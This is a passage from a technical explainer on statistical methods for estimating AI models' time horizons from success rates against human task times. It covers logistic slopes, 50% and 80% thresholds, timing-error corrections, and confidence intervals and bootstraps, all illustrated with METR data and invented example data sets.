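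Nguyen and Fithian add a reference line to this kind of plot that rises 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log human time. If difficulty followed that line, human time would account for half of the variation in difficulty. Wherever the fitted curve is much flatter than the line, knowing how long a question takes people does little to help predict whether a model will solve it.

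If a flat stretch appears, the experimenter can check whether it comes from human time or from the choice of questions by looking at one kind of question at a time, such as arithmetic problems that take people from 3 seconds to 5 minutes, and seeing whether success still levels off. This works only if at least two kinds of question cover the full range of lengths, so it helps to plan for it before writing the questions. If success declines steadily on arithmetic and on logic puzzles when they are plotted separately, but plateaus in the combined data, the likely cause is a change in the mix of questions. Adding questions of either kind at the missing lengths would then help more than fitting a more flexible curve.

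## How much does the horizon change between 50 and 80 percent success?

A model's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% time horizon, and on METR's software tasks it has been from 4 to more than 10 times shorter. In a logistic fit, this factor depends only on the slope β, which is hard to estimate from a small task suite. The same answers can therefore give a fairly stable 50% horizon but an 80% horizon that is too uncertain to be much use.

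### The formula for other success rates

The 80% horizon follows from the odds form of the success curve. At 80 percent success the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the human time t must satisfy (h/t)^β = 4. Solving for t gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The same steps give the horizon at any success rate q as h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β). Barry presents this formula in his research note for METR.

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 4^(1/β). Since h cancels, two models with the same slope have the same ratio, even if one has a horizon of 20 seconds and the other 5 hours. The next table applies the formula to a model with a 50% horizon of 3 minutes.

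| Success rate | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 50% | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 90 seconds | 45 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 95% | 41 seconds | 9 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 99% | 18 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 0.09 seconds |

A logistic fit makes the 20% horizon longer than the 50% horizon by the same factor that the 50% horizon is longer than the 80% horizon. This holds for every model because the curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom can't be fitted separately. Thomas Kwa warned in the January post for METR that, as a result, a model can get better at tasks near its 20% horizon and end up with a shorter 80% horizon. He described the 80% figure as something of an afterthought that METR had added as a robustness check.

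### Data sets A and B at 80 percent

The constructed data sets show how much this can matter. Data set A has questions of 2 and 8 minutes, and B has questions of 4 and 16 minutes. As before, the rows differ only in how many of the longer questions the model solves.

| Longer questions solved | 80% horizon, data set A | 80% horizon, data set B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 71 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 4 of 20 | 56 seconds | 19 seconds |
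| 6 of 20 | 41 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 7 of 20 | 32 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 8 of 20 | 22 seconds | none |

In data set B, two more or two fewer correct answers out of forty move the 80% horizon between a minute and less than a second, a factor of about 70, while the 50% horizon moves by a factor of 2.6. One further success lowers the 80% horizon to 2 milliseconds, which is not credible. The 0.9-second estimate is almost as implausible, and the 19-second estimate comes from the same calculation.

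Data set A does much better, although its 80% horizon also moves the wrong way. If the model solves 6 of the 8-minute questions instead of 4, its 50% horizon rises from 2.7 to 3.1 minutes, but its 80% horizon falls from 56 to 41 seconds. This happens because the model solved only 60 percent of the 2-minute questions, so the curve reaches 80 percent below 2 minutes, where there are no questions. The 80% horizon can therefore be an extrapolation even when a suite has questions on both sides of the 50% horizon.

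Adding shorter questions also helps estimate the 80% horizon, but they have to be shorter than the ones needed for the 50% horizon. If the experimenter adds 20 questions of 15 seconds to data set B and the model solves 16 of them, the estimated 80% horizon is 15 seconds. If the model had solved 2 or 6 of the 16-minute questions, the estimate would move only to 18 or 13 seconds, because it now depends mostly on the 15-second questions. If the model had solved 14 or 18 of those, the estimate would have been 6 or 34 seconds, so 20 questions of the right length are still too few for a precise estimate.

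### Ratios on METR's software tasks

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. By the formula, these ratios correspond to slopes of about 0.8 to 1. The ratios come mostly from agents, so answer-only slopes may differ.

The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizons every 207 days. Kwa and colleagues took this as a check that choosing 50% did not affect the long-run trend. The check is weaker than it sounds because both horizons come from the same fitted curve for each model. If the slope were the same for every model, the two doubling times would be identical. Their closeness mainly shows that slopes did not drift much in one direction between 2019 and 2025.

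The ratio for a single model can be well outside this range. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio is nearly 11, which implies a slope just under 0.6. When METR published the result in December 2025, the 50% horizon was the longest it had reported, but the 80% horizon was shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes.

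METR's explanation was that Claude Opus 4.5 did unusually well on the longer tasks, which flattened its curve. The same thing happens in data set A when the model solves more of the 8-minute questions. A low 80% horizon can therefore mean that a model is unreliable on fairly short tasks or that it is surprisingly good at long ones. The two fitted numbers don't distinguish these cases, so the experimenter has to look at the success rates on the short tasks.

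The ratios may also be somewhat too large. All of these figures use METR's old slope penalty, which generally lowered the 80% horizons. Failures on very easy tasks also lower the 80% horizons, and removing the penalty would not correct for this.

In Barry's comparison of curve shapes, the reasonable alternatives to the logistic fit lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100 percent for recent models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates differed by a factor of about 2 at 80 percent, compared with 1.5 at 50 percent. Leaving out the publicly available tasks also generally changed the 80% horizons more than the 50% ones.

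If all models share one slope, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is the same for every model, so reporting both horizons adds no information about how the models differ. Barry's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a ratio of just over 5 under the shared slope, compared with about 10 under the separate fit. Given how well the shared slope predicted, a ratio near 5 may be the better guess for that model too.

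### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

Jonas Moss's argument in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026) starts from the fact that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In Moss's item response model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. A task two standard deviations harder is as hard as an average task more than 20 times longer.

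"80 percent success" can mean two things. Moss defines the *typical* horizon as the length at which the model has an 80 percent chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it has an 80 percent chance on a randomly chosen task. The marginal horizon is shorter because the chance of success can fall much further below 80 percent on hard tasks than it can rise above 80 percent on easy ones. At 50 percent, the two effects cancel and the horizons are equal.

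A hypothetical answer-only model shows the difference between typical and marginal horizons. On questions of average difficulty, it has a 50 percent horizon of 40 seconds and a slope of 2, so its typical 80 percent horizon is 20 seconds. In this example, half the questions of each length are as hard as an average question four times as long, and the other half are as easy as one a quarter as long. On 20-second questions, the model solves 98 percent of the easy half and 20 percent of the hard half, or 59 percent overall. Its marginal 80 percent horizon is about 8 seconds, the length at which it solves 80 percent of all questions.

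Moss thought that the marginal horizon mattered in practice and that METR's figures roughly measured the typical horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Moss's model gave 21 minutes for the typical horizon and 0.8 minutes for the marginal one. If METR was measuring the typical horizon, its 80% figures overstated what models can do by roughly a factor of ten.

Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. The results that determine the fitted curve near one hour include every attempt at every one-hour task, whether easy or hard for its length, and METR never calculates an average difficulty for a given length. Barry agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right one to estimate, but explained that this requires an extra averaging step only in a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty. A plain logistic fit has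 no such term, so the spread in difficulty makes its slope shallower.

The invented model supports Kwa and Barry. With equal numbers of questions at each doubling from 5 to 320 seconds, a plain logistic fit to the model's overall success rates gives a slope of 0.89 and an 80% horizon of 8.4 seconds. This is close to the marginal value of about 8 seconds and far from the typical value of 20 seconds. The fit does not use information about which questions are hard.

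Moss conceded that calling METR's horizons typical was wrong, but doubted that they were marginal either, since the fit does no explicit averaging over tasks. This doubt seems reasonable if it concerns the exact shape of the curve. Averaging over difficulties doesn't in general produce an exactly logistic curve, so the fit only approximates the marginal horizon. But the doubt doesn't support the claim of a tenfold error, because the success curve that METR's fit approximates is by definition an average over tasks.

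The estimates still differ widely. For the newest model in Moss's first analysis, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was by then 42 minutes, compared with 110 minutes (typical) and 5 minutes (marginal) in Moss's model. Barry had built his own model using the marginal definition, and his 80% horizons for the strongest recent models were about twice METR's. He thought that part of this difference came from his choice of data, and most of his estimates were within the uncertainty bounds. He guessed that Moss's low figures came from treating errors in the human times as differences in difficulty.

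Using the same definition and largely the same kind of data, one statistician got a higher estimate than METR and the other got a lower one. By the end of the exchange, Moss thought that estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on prior assumptions. This problem would be worse for an answer-only suite with a few dozen questions than for METR's suite.

Nguyen and Fithian got more encouraging results with a larger data set. Their combined model, which averages over task difficulties, scored better than the shared-slope logistic fit at nearly every success rate above about 40 percent. This suggests that modelling differences in difficulty is worthwhile when the 80 percent horizon matters and many models have been tested on a couple of hundred tasks.

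### Which threshold to use

The 50% horizon is the better choice for ranking answer-only models or tracking their progress. It depends least on the fitted slope, as long as the suite has questions both shorter and longer than the horizon. Wrong answer keys and formatting mistakes also affect it less.

The 80% horizon helps in deciding which questions to give a model. A model with a 50% horizon of 3 minutes might well fail a quarter of the questions that take a person one minute, so it can't be relied on for every question shorter than 3 minutes. Even 80 percent is low for many purposes. Kwa estimates that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, because failures are serious or hard to notice.

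Oversight often calls for a threshold below 50 percent. Someone checking whether a model could work out a plan without writing anything down would worry about a 20 percent chance of success, and perhaps about a much smaller one. By the formula, the model with a 50% horizon of 3 minutes and a slope of 0.6 solves 20 percent of the questions that take a person half an hour. Quoting its 80% horizon of 18 seconds would make it look far more limited than it is. But the 20% horizon has the same weakness as the 80% one, and estimating it requires questions of about that length, in this case around half an hour.

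If the suite has enough questions near the estimated 80% horizon, the estimate can be checked directly, because the observed success rate on those questions should be about 80 percent. With 20 questions this is a loose test, since 16 successes are compatible with true rates from 56 to 94 percent. It would still quickly show that an estimate like the one from data set B is unsupported, because no question there comes close to the claimed horizon.

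### Success rates of 95 percent and above

The formula gives a 99% horizon for any model with a positive slope, but the result can be meaningless. For a slope of 0.6, the table lists 0.09 seconds, which is too short for anyone to read a question. Kwa and colleagues say their data do not allow them to measure horizons confidently at levels such as 95%.

One obstacle is the number of questions required. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model succeeds at least 95 percent of the time at some length, the model must answer 59 unrelated questions of that length without a failure. A model whose true success rate is 97 percent would do this only about one time in six, so a realistic test needs considerably more questions. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon takes about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of human times. For an answer-only suite with six lengths from 5 to 160 seconds,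 that comes to about 1,800 questions.

Scoring errors are a harder obstacle, because adding questions doesn't reduce them. If the answer key is wrong for 2 percent of the questions at every length, the model fails all of those, and its slope is 1, then the 50% horizon calculated from its raw success rate is only 4 percent too short, the 80% horizon is 10 percent too short, and the 95% horizon is 40 percent too short. There is no 99% horizon, since the raw success rate can't exceed 98 percent. Kwa describes this last case as a benchmark on which every model would have an estimated 99% horizon of zero, and says that measuring a 99% horizon would require an error rate far below 1 percent.

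The tasks would also have to be very short. METR says short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to get reliable human times for them. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are so alike, but it is extrapolating from two points on the same fitted curves.

Answer-only questions have an advantage here, since a program can write thousands of arithmetic problems and compute their answers without error. Such a suite could support a 99% horizon for that one kind of arithmetic. It would not provide the diversity that Kwa asks for, which is meant to capture the kinds of questions the model gets wrong. If 1 question in 50 in actual use is of a kind that the program never generates and the model always fails, the model's real success rate is at most 98%.

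## How do errors in the human times distort the fit?

The fits so far have treated each question's human time as exact. These times come from timing a few people or from a researcher's estimate, and either can be far off. Random errors in the times flatten the success curve and push the 50% horizon away from the middle of the task set. These errors matter much more when all the questions are short.

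Barry estimated the size of these errors on software tasks in his March 2026 note for METR. He assumed that each person's time is the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and estimated how much that factor varies from tasks that several people had completed. About 80 percent of single timings are within a factor of roughly 3 of the true length. He also checked researchers' estimates against later timings of the same tasks, and found that about 80 percent of the estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length. In natural logarithms, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.78 for single timings and 1.05 for estimates.

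### Why random error flattens the curve

In a set of questions centred on 40 seconds, each timed by one person, some questions recorded at 5 seconds usually take 10 or 15 seconds, but the person was quick that time. Fewer are 2-second questions that the person was slow on, because the set contains fewer 2-second questions. Questions recorded at 5 seconds are therefore harder, on average, than true 5-second questions, and a model solves fewer of them than its true success curve implies. At the long end, the recorded times are too long on average, so the model solves more questions than the curve implies. Both errors make success seem to depend less on human time than it does.

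Hardin and Carroll (2003), in *Measurement error, GLMs, and notational conventions*, illustrate this by fitting an ordinary straight line to ten simulated points. Errors as large as the true differences between the points spread them out horizontally and reduce the slope from 1.15 to 0.53. Stefanski and Carroll (1985), in *Covariate Measurement Error in Logistic Regression*, show that a logistic fit that ignores such errors stays biased even in very large samples.

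### The size of the effect

The calculation is simple if the logarithms of the true human times follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the errors follow one with standard deviation u. The share of the variation in the recorded times that reflects real differences between questions is

r = s²/(s² + u²).

Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in their notes for a course on measurement error, call this the reliability ratio. In a straight-line fit, the slope shrinks by exactly this factor. For logistic regression, Spicker and Wallace (2019), in *Measurement error and precision medicine*, give a standard approximation, which for a success curve becomes

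fitted β ≈ rβ/√(1 + β²(1 − r)s²/1.7²).

The term (1 − r)s² is the variation in true log time among questions with the same recorded time.

Suppose the true slope is 1, one person has timed each question (u = 0.78), and the set of questions is narrow (s = 1). If the set is centred on 40 seconds, about 95 percent of the questions truly take between 6 seconds and 5 minutes. Then r = 1/1.61 ≈ 0.62, the square root is about 1.06, and the fitted slope is about 0.58. With a wider set (s = 2.5), r is 0.91 and the slope falls only to about 0.83.

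The 50% horizon moves as well. Among questions with recorded time w, the average true log time is m + r(ln w − m), where m is the centre of the set in log time. The fitted curve crosses 50 percent where this average equals ln h, which gives

ln(fitted h) − m = (ln h − m)/r.

The error therefore multiplies the horizon's distance from the centre, in log time, by 1/r, which is about 1.6 in the narrow set and 1.1 in the wide one.

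| True 50% horizon | Fitted, narrow set | Fitted, wide set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.3 seconds | 8.7 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 13 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 40 seconds | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 80 seconds | 2.0 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 160 seconds | 6.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

The models stay in the same order, but the gaps between their estimated horizons grow. In the narrow set, a model whose true horizon is twice another's appears to have one three times as long, so progress over time would look about 60 percent faster than it is. Even the model at the centre, whose 50% horizon is estimated correctly, gets an 80% horizon of under 4 seconds instead of 10, because the 80% horizon depends on the slope.

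Errors in the human times distort the fit more when a set contains only short questions, because the true times differ less while the errors may be just as large. METR's tasks cover such a wide range that mistaking a 10-minute task for a 30-minute one hardly changes its place in the order. In a set that runs from 5 seconds to 5 minutes, the same threefold error covers more than a quarter of the range on a log scale. Most answer-only work also can't achieve a spread of 2.5. With a centre of 40 seconds, the set would have to include questions that take a person a third of a second and others that take an hour and a half.

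Answer-only suites often consist mostly of questions that take humans longer than the model's horizon. The horizon is then below the centre, and timing errors make it look even shorter. For example, a model with a 10-second horizon would seem to have one of about 4 seconds. Underestimating the horizon is the more dangerous error for someone who wants to know how much a model can work out without writing.

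These figures assume that Barry's 0.78 applies to short questions, but that value comes from software tasks that mostly take minutes or hours. Timings of simple arithmetic may well agree more closely.

### Better times before a better fit

The most direct remedy is to have more people attempt each question. With four independent timings per question, the standard deviation of the error in their geometric mean is 0.39 instead of 0.78. The slope in the narrow set is then about 0.85, slightly better than in the wide set with single timings, and the 10-second horizon is estimated at 8.1 seconds. Replacing the timings with researchers' estimates makes the distortion worse. At Barry's error of 1.05, the slope is 0.44 and a doubled horizon looks more than quadrupled.

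Repeated timings also show how large the error is, which allows a correction called regression calibration. The experimenter replaces each recorded time w with the best guess at the true time, which is m + r(ln w − m) in log time, and then fits the curve as usual. In the narrow set, a recorded 5 seconds becomes 11 seconds. The correction returns the 50% horizon to its true value and raises the slope from 0.58 to 0.94. The slope is still too low, and the shortfall grows when the curve is steep and the times are unreliable. In simulations, *Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error* (2016) found that regression calibration still underestimated a large effect when r was 0.5.

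The experimenter should calculate r from the suite being used. Carroll and Ruppert warn strongly against taking it from another data set, because r depends on how much the true values vary. They compare two nutrition studies that used the same questionnaire. The differences between measurements had nearly equal variances, 47 and 45, which suggests similar errors. But the sums had variances of 152 and 296, so the true values varied much more in one study than in the other. For an answer-only suite, the experimenter could perhaps use METR's 0.78 as a rough guess at the error, but should not use METR's r.

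When a program generates the questions, such as multiplication problems, the experimenter can time a sample from each template and assign the template's typical time to all its problems, instead of timing each problem once. The true times then scatter around the assigned ones. Statisticians call this *Berkson error*, and it distorts the fit much less. In a straight-line fit, it leaves the slope unbiased. In the logistic example, true times that scatter around the assigned ones by 0.78 reduce the slope only to 0.91 and do not move the 50% horizon. The assigned times must be right on average for this to work, so each template needs a reasonable number of timings.

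*BRIDGE* avoids some of the problem because it predicts human times from models' results, rather than results from human times. Random error in the quantity that a straight line predicts makes the line less precise but doesn't flatten it.

### Adding noise to remove it

Barry tried to correct METR's horizons with simulation extrapolation (SIMEX), which Cook and Stefanski introduced in 1992. This method deliberately increases the errors, measures how the estimate changes, and extrapolates the trend back to zero error.

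In the narrow set, the model with a true horizon of 10 seconds has a fitted horizon of 4.3 seconds. If the experimenter adds as much random error to the recorded times as they already contain, the fitted horizon drops by a factor of 2.3, to about 1.9 seconds. Extrapolating back to zero error means multiplying 4.3 by 2.3, which recovers the true 10 seconds. The correction is this accurate because the example has normal distributions and a known amount of error.

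For METR's tasks, Barry set the error at 0.78 for a single timing, less where several people had succeeded, and 1.05 for an estimate. He treated the SWAA times as exact because METR had collected them differently and they hardly affected the results he cared about. At each level of added noise he created 200 altered data sets and refitted the curve to all of them. He then fitted the relation

horizon with added noise = original horizon × e^(ck),

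where k is the added error variance as a multiple of the original variance and c is a number estimated from the simulations. Setting k to −1 gives the corrected horizon.

After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 36 percent, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and its 80% horizon rose by 9 percent, to 1 hour 16 minutes. Both changes fit the pattern above, since this model's horizon is near the long end of the suite. The correction also brought the estimates from different curves closer together. The logistic fit, the version with a reliability ceiling, the shared-slope fit and the Weibull curve gave 50% horizons from a little over 8 hours to 12 hours before the correction, and from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes after it. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizon for models before Claude Opus 4.5.

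Barry warns against relying on these numbers because the method extends an erratic trend into a region where no data can exist. When he added about as much noise as he thinks the times already contain, the 95 percent range of results for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from no change to an increase of 150 percent. Overall, he thinks errors in the times might account for about 30 percent of the 50% horizons of the strongest models, but he cannot rule out anything from zero to 60 percent. METR's published confidence intervals do not include this source of uncertainty.

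He also tried a cruder check that needs no extrapolation. The longest recorded times in a noisy set are probably too long, so he lowered every time above 8 hours to 8 hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 percent. An answer-only suite could use the same check on its longest times and a similar one on its shortest, raising implausibly short times to a sensible minimum.

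Kwa and colleagues ran a related test in 2025, multiplying every task's duration by a random factor drawn from the spread of real timings to see how much their forecasts changed. This shows the effect of adding more noise, but without the backward step it can't remove the bias from the noise already present.

### Reading time and timing overhead

A fixed timing error, such as a few seconds of overhead, hardly matters for an hour-long task but can dominate the measured time for a ten-second one. METR timed the SWAA items on a separate web page to avoid such overhead.

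A fixed delay distorts the curve differently from random error. If the clock runs for an extra 10 seconds on every question, the recorded time triples for a 5-second question but rises by only 6 percent for a 160-second one. This squeezes the short questions together on the log scale, so success appears to fall faster with human time than it does. For the invented model with a 40-second horizon and a slope of 1, tested at six lengths from 5 to 160 seconds, a plain fit gives a horizon of 55 seconds and a slope of about 1.4. Hardin and Carroll call it a common misconception that measurement error always flattens a slope, and a fixed delay is a counterexample.

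Reading time is harder to classify. People spent much of the recorded time on METR's shorter HCAST tasks reading instructions, and Kwa and colleagues note that this overhead has little to do with how hard the task is. Even the SWAA times include reading the question. For fill-in items, people could keep trying until they got the answer right, so some of the recorded times include wrong attempts.

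A word problem of 60 words might take 15 seconds to read and 5 seconds to solve. Recording it as a 20-second question is correct if human time includes reading. But if the horizon is meant to measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing, the 15 seconds of reading are irrelevant. The experimenter can subtract a fixed reading time from every question if they all take about equally long to read, but if some are much wordier than others, the differences in reading time act much like random error and flatten the curve. Writing all the questions in a similar, brief form avoids most of this error.

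### A constant factor

If the people timed were all twice as slow as the people the horizon is meant to describe, every recorded time is twice as long as it should be. On a log scale, this shifts all the questions by the same distance, so every horizon doubles while the slope, the ranking of models and the rate of growth stay the same. Nobody can detect this error by adjusting the curve, because the model's results fit equally well either way.

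On a few real issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, while another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113. The average ratio between the two groups' times rescales the horizons, and the variation around it behaves like random error.

The factor can also change steadily with task length, which does alter the slope. For example, annotators underestimated the times for the shortest SWE-bench Verified tasks. This shortens weak models' horizons the most, so growth looks too fast. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks, and Kwa and colleagues consider the annotations a possible reason for the difference. Times that count only people who succeeded also tend to be too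 short, but the error is largest for long tasks, where more than half of the attempts often failed.

Timing a second group of people on a few dozen questions from across the suite can help to tell these errors apart. The experimenter plots the ratio of the two groups' times against length. A level ratio suggests a constant factor, while one that drifts with length means the slope depends on which group's times the fit uses. Scatter around the trend comes from random error and any real differences in what the two groups find hard.

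## How wide is the uncertainty around a horizon of a few minutes?

Data sets A and B have similar estimated horizons, 2.7 and 2.3 minutes, but they narrow down the true horizon very differently. The 40 answers in data set A put it somewhere between about 40 seconds and 5 minutes. The 40 in data set B show little more than that it is probably under 6 minutes. A much larger suite helps less than one might hope. METR has over 200 software tasks with several attempts at each, and its 95 percent confidence intervals still often extend a factor of two in both directions. (A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would include the true value in about 95 percent of repeated tests.)

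### Factors instead of minutes

The textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For data set B, calculating it in minutes gives a range from −2.0 to 6.5, but a time horizon can't be negative. Calculating it on ln h instead gives limits equal to the horizon divided and multiplied by the same factor, so the lower limit is always above zero.

Real intervals also look more symmetric as ratios. In January 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, with an interval from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes. The upper limit is almost twice as many minutes from the estimate as the lower limit, but both differ from it by a factor of a little over 2.

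An interval can still be lopsided on a logarithmic scale if tasks are scarce on one side of the horizon. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The lower limit was a factor of 2.6 below the estimate, and the upper limit was a factor of 4.4 above it. That suite had only 14 tasks that took people 8 hours or more. After METR raised the number to 31, the upper limit was 2.3 times the new estimate. Answer-only suites tend to have few quick questions, so their intervals will usually extend further below the estimate than above it.

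### Three intervals for data sets A and B

The *delta method* is the quickest. The log-odds at each length have a standard error of 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of questions and p the success rate. In data set A, this is 0.46 at 2 minutes and 0.56 at 8 minutes. A small change in the log-odds at 2 minutes moves ln h by 0.60 times as much, and one at 8 minutes moves it by 0.18 times as much. The standard error of ln h is therefore

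√((0.60 × 0.46)² + (0.18 × 0.56)²) ≈ 0.29.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.57, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in each direction and an interval from 1.5 to 4.8 minutes. For data set B, the same steps give a factor of 6.7 and an interval from 20 seconds to 15 minutes.

The delta method assumes that ln h changes linearly with errors in the fitted parameters, which is a poor approximation when the slope β is close to zero. If the model had solved 6 instead of 4 of the 16-minute questions in data set B, the delta interval would run from a sixth of a second to nearly 8 hours. An interval whose width depends this much on two answers is a poor guide to the uncertainty.

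*Fieller's method*, which E. C. Fieller described in a 1954 paper, accounts for uncertainty in the slope. Toxicologists use it for the median effective dose, the dose at which half of the subjects respond, and the calculation is the same with human time in place of dose. The interval contains every length at which the fitted log-odds are within 1.96 standard errors of zero, the value at the true horizon.

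At 1 minute, the curve for data set A has log-odds of 1.30, with a standard error of 0.74. That is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the interval includes 1 minute, although the delta method excludes it. At 30 seconds, the log-odds are 2.20 and the standard error is 1.07. That is slightly more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the interval excludes 30 seconds. The full interval runs from 40 seconds to 5.0 minutes.

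For data set B, the method easily excludes a horizon of 8 minutes, but it can't exclude one of 1 second. The fitted log-odds at 1 second are 3.5, equivalent to a success rate of 97 percent, but the standard error is 3.2. The method can't exclude shorter horizons either, because the standard error grows about as fast as the log-odds, so the interval has no lower limit. The interval also includes everything above 64 minutes, because the data can't rule out a curve that rises with length. It excludes only the range from 6 to 64 minutes.

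This happens whenever the slope is not significantly different from zero. The slope in data set B is 0.71, and its 95 percent interval, from −0.31 to 1.73, includes zero. If we assume that success never rises with human time, we can discard the part above 64 minutes, which leaves a horizon of less than 6 minutes.

The third method, *profile likelihood*, also tests one possible horizon at a time. It fixes h, finds the best slope for that h, and keeps h if the log-likelihood is within 1.92 of its overall maximum.

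| Method | Data set A | Data set B |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 1.5 to 4.8 minutes | 20 seconds to 15 minutes |
| Fieller | 40 seconds to 5.0 minutes | everything except 6 to 64 minutes |
| Profile likelihood | 44 seconds to 4.8 minutes | everything except 6 minutes to 2 hours |

For data set A, the methods give nearly the same upper limit but different lower limits, because no question takes less than 2 minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter and much less certain. Its estimate is 56 seconds, with a Fieller interval from 0.4 seconds to 1.9 minutes.

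Profile likelihood seems the best default for a small suite because it also works when successes and failures don't overlap. For the model that solved all 20 of the 30-second questions and none of the 20 two-minute ones, the standard errors that the other two methods need are infinite. Profile likelihood still gives an interval from 30 seconds to 2 minutes, which matches the data.

### What narrows the interval

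If the success rates in data set B stayed the same, the experimenter would need 42 questions at each length before Fieller's method gave any lower limit. With 100 at each length, the interval would run from 15 seconds to 4.0 minutes. If the experimenter instead added 20 one-minute questions to the original 40 and the model solved 13 of them, the interval would run from 28 seconds to 5.3 minutes. Those 20 questions would narrow the interval slightly more than 160 extra questions at the old lengths.

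Where the questions already fall on both sides of the horizon, as in data set A, the interval's width in log time is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. By the delta method, narrowing the interval from a factor of 1.8 each way to a factor of 1.5 takes about 80 questions in total, and narrowing it to 1.25 takes about 260.

### METR's hierarchical bootstrap

The intervals so far treat the questions as unrelated. METR's tasks come in families, and its method, the *hierarchical bootstrap*, imitates the effect of having drawn different families, tasks and attempts. One round has four steps:

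1. Draw families at random from the suite until there are as many as before, allowing repeats. With 79 families, a typical draw misses about 37 percent of them and includes others two or more times.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each drawn task, draw from the model's attempts in the same way.
4. Recompute the family weights and fit h and β to the result.

Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 such resamples. The usual 95 percent interval discards the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the resulting horizons and reports the range of the rest. METR now resamples separately for each model and recomputes the weights each time, as Barry describes. An earlier version of the code did not recompute the weights.

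METR's interval describes how much a horizon might change with an entirely new set of tasks. Repeating the test on the same tasks would change the estimate much less. In January 2026, METR ran three models on its new suite with its old and new evaluation software. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes with one and 5 with the other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57 minutes, and o3's was 116 and 119. The intervals were far wider than these differences. GPT-4o's ran from 3 to 12 minutes under the old software.

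For data set A, where the questions are unrelated, a simpler bootstrap is enough. Redrawing the 20 answers at each length gives an interval from 53 seconds to 4.7 minutes, close to the profile likelihood interval.

### Resamples without a usable horizon

In 11 percent of data set B's resamples, the success rate on the 16-minute questions equals or exceeds the rate on the 4-minute ones. The fitted curve then either is flat and has no horizon, or rises with length. This happens in only 0.5 percent of data set A's resamples.

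A program may drop such resamples, either deliberately or because the fit raises an error. For data set B, this gives an interval from 1.2 seconds to 6.1 minutes. The interval should have no lower limit, and it has one only because the program discarded the resamples with the least evidence that success falls with length.

It is worse to keep the rising curves and treat their crossing points as horizons. The rising curve with 8 and 9 successes crosses at 62 minutes, and others cross after many hours, so a few poor results on the shorter questions would extend the upper limit to hours.

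A better rule is to count these resamples as horizons shorter than any tested length. In nearly all of them, the model fails most questions at both lengths, so if success falls with length, the horizon must be shorter than both. These resamples make up more than 2.5 percent of the total, so the interval has no lower limit. Its upper limit is 5.8 minutes. This interval agrees with Fieller's method and profile likelihood once the experimenter has ruled out rising curves. In a suite where the model solves most questions at every length, such resamples should instead count as horizons longer than any tested length.

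Some of Barry's local regression curves never crossed 50%, so he gave no corrected 50% horizon for that method. This seems better than averaging the horizons from only the curves that did cross.

### A suite with only a few families

The bootstrap can only redraw families already in the suite, so with few families it underestimates how different a new set could be. Consider a plain average over families whose results follow a normal distribution. With five families, the bootstrap's standard error is 11 percent too small on average, and its interval extends about 1.96 of those standard errors each way when the correct multiplier is 2.78. Together, these errors make the interval only about 63 percent as wide as it should be. The figure rises to about 82 percent with 10 families and about 98 percent with METR's 79.

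The bootstrap can go wrong in more ways for a horizon than for an average, because a horizon is more complicated. If a suite has three families, one resample in nine consists of a single family repeated three times. If only two of five families contain short questions, about 8 percent of resamples include neither, and the fit has to extrapolate as it does in data set B.

An answer-only suite built from a few templates can have thousands of questions but only a handful of families. Resampling the questions as if they were unrelated would then give a very narrow interval that applies only to new questions from the same templates. Writing more templates would fix this. Until then, reporting the horizon with each family left out in turn may be more informative than a bootstrap over so few families.

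### Why repeated attempts add so little

Running the model again is much cheaper than timing people on a new question, but extra attempts don't make up well for a small suite because attempts at the same task usually have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 percent of the sets of attempts in METR's data, the attempts all succeeded or all failed.

If the correlation between attempts at a task of a given length is ρ, then k attempts provide as much information about the average success rate as

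k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

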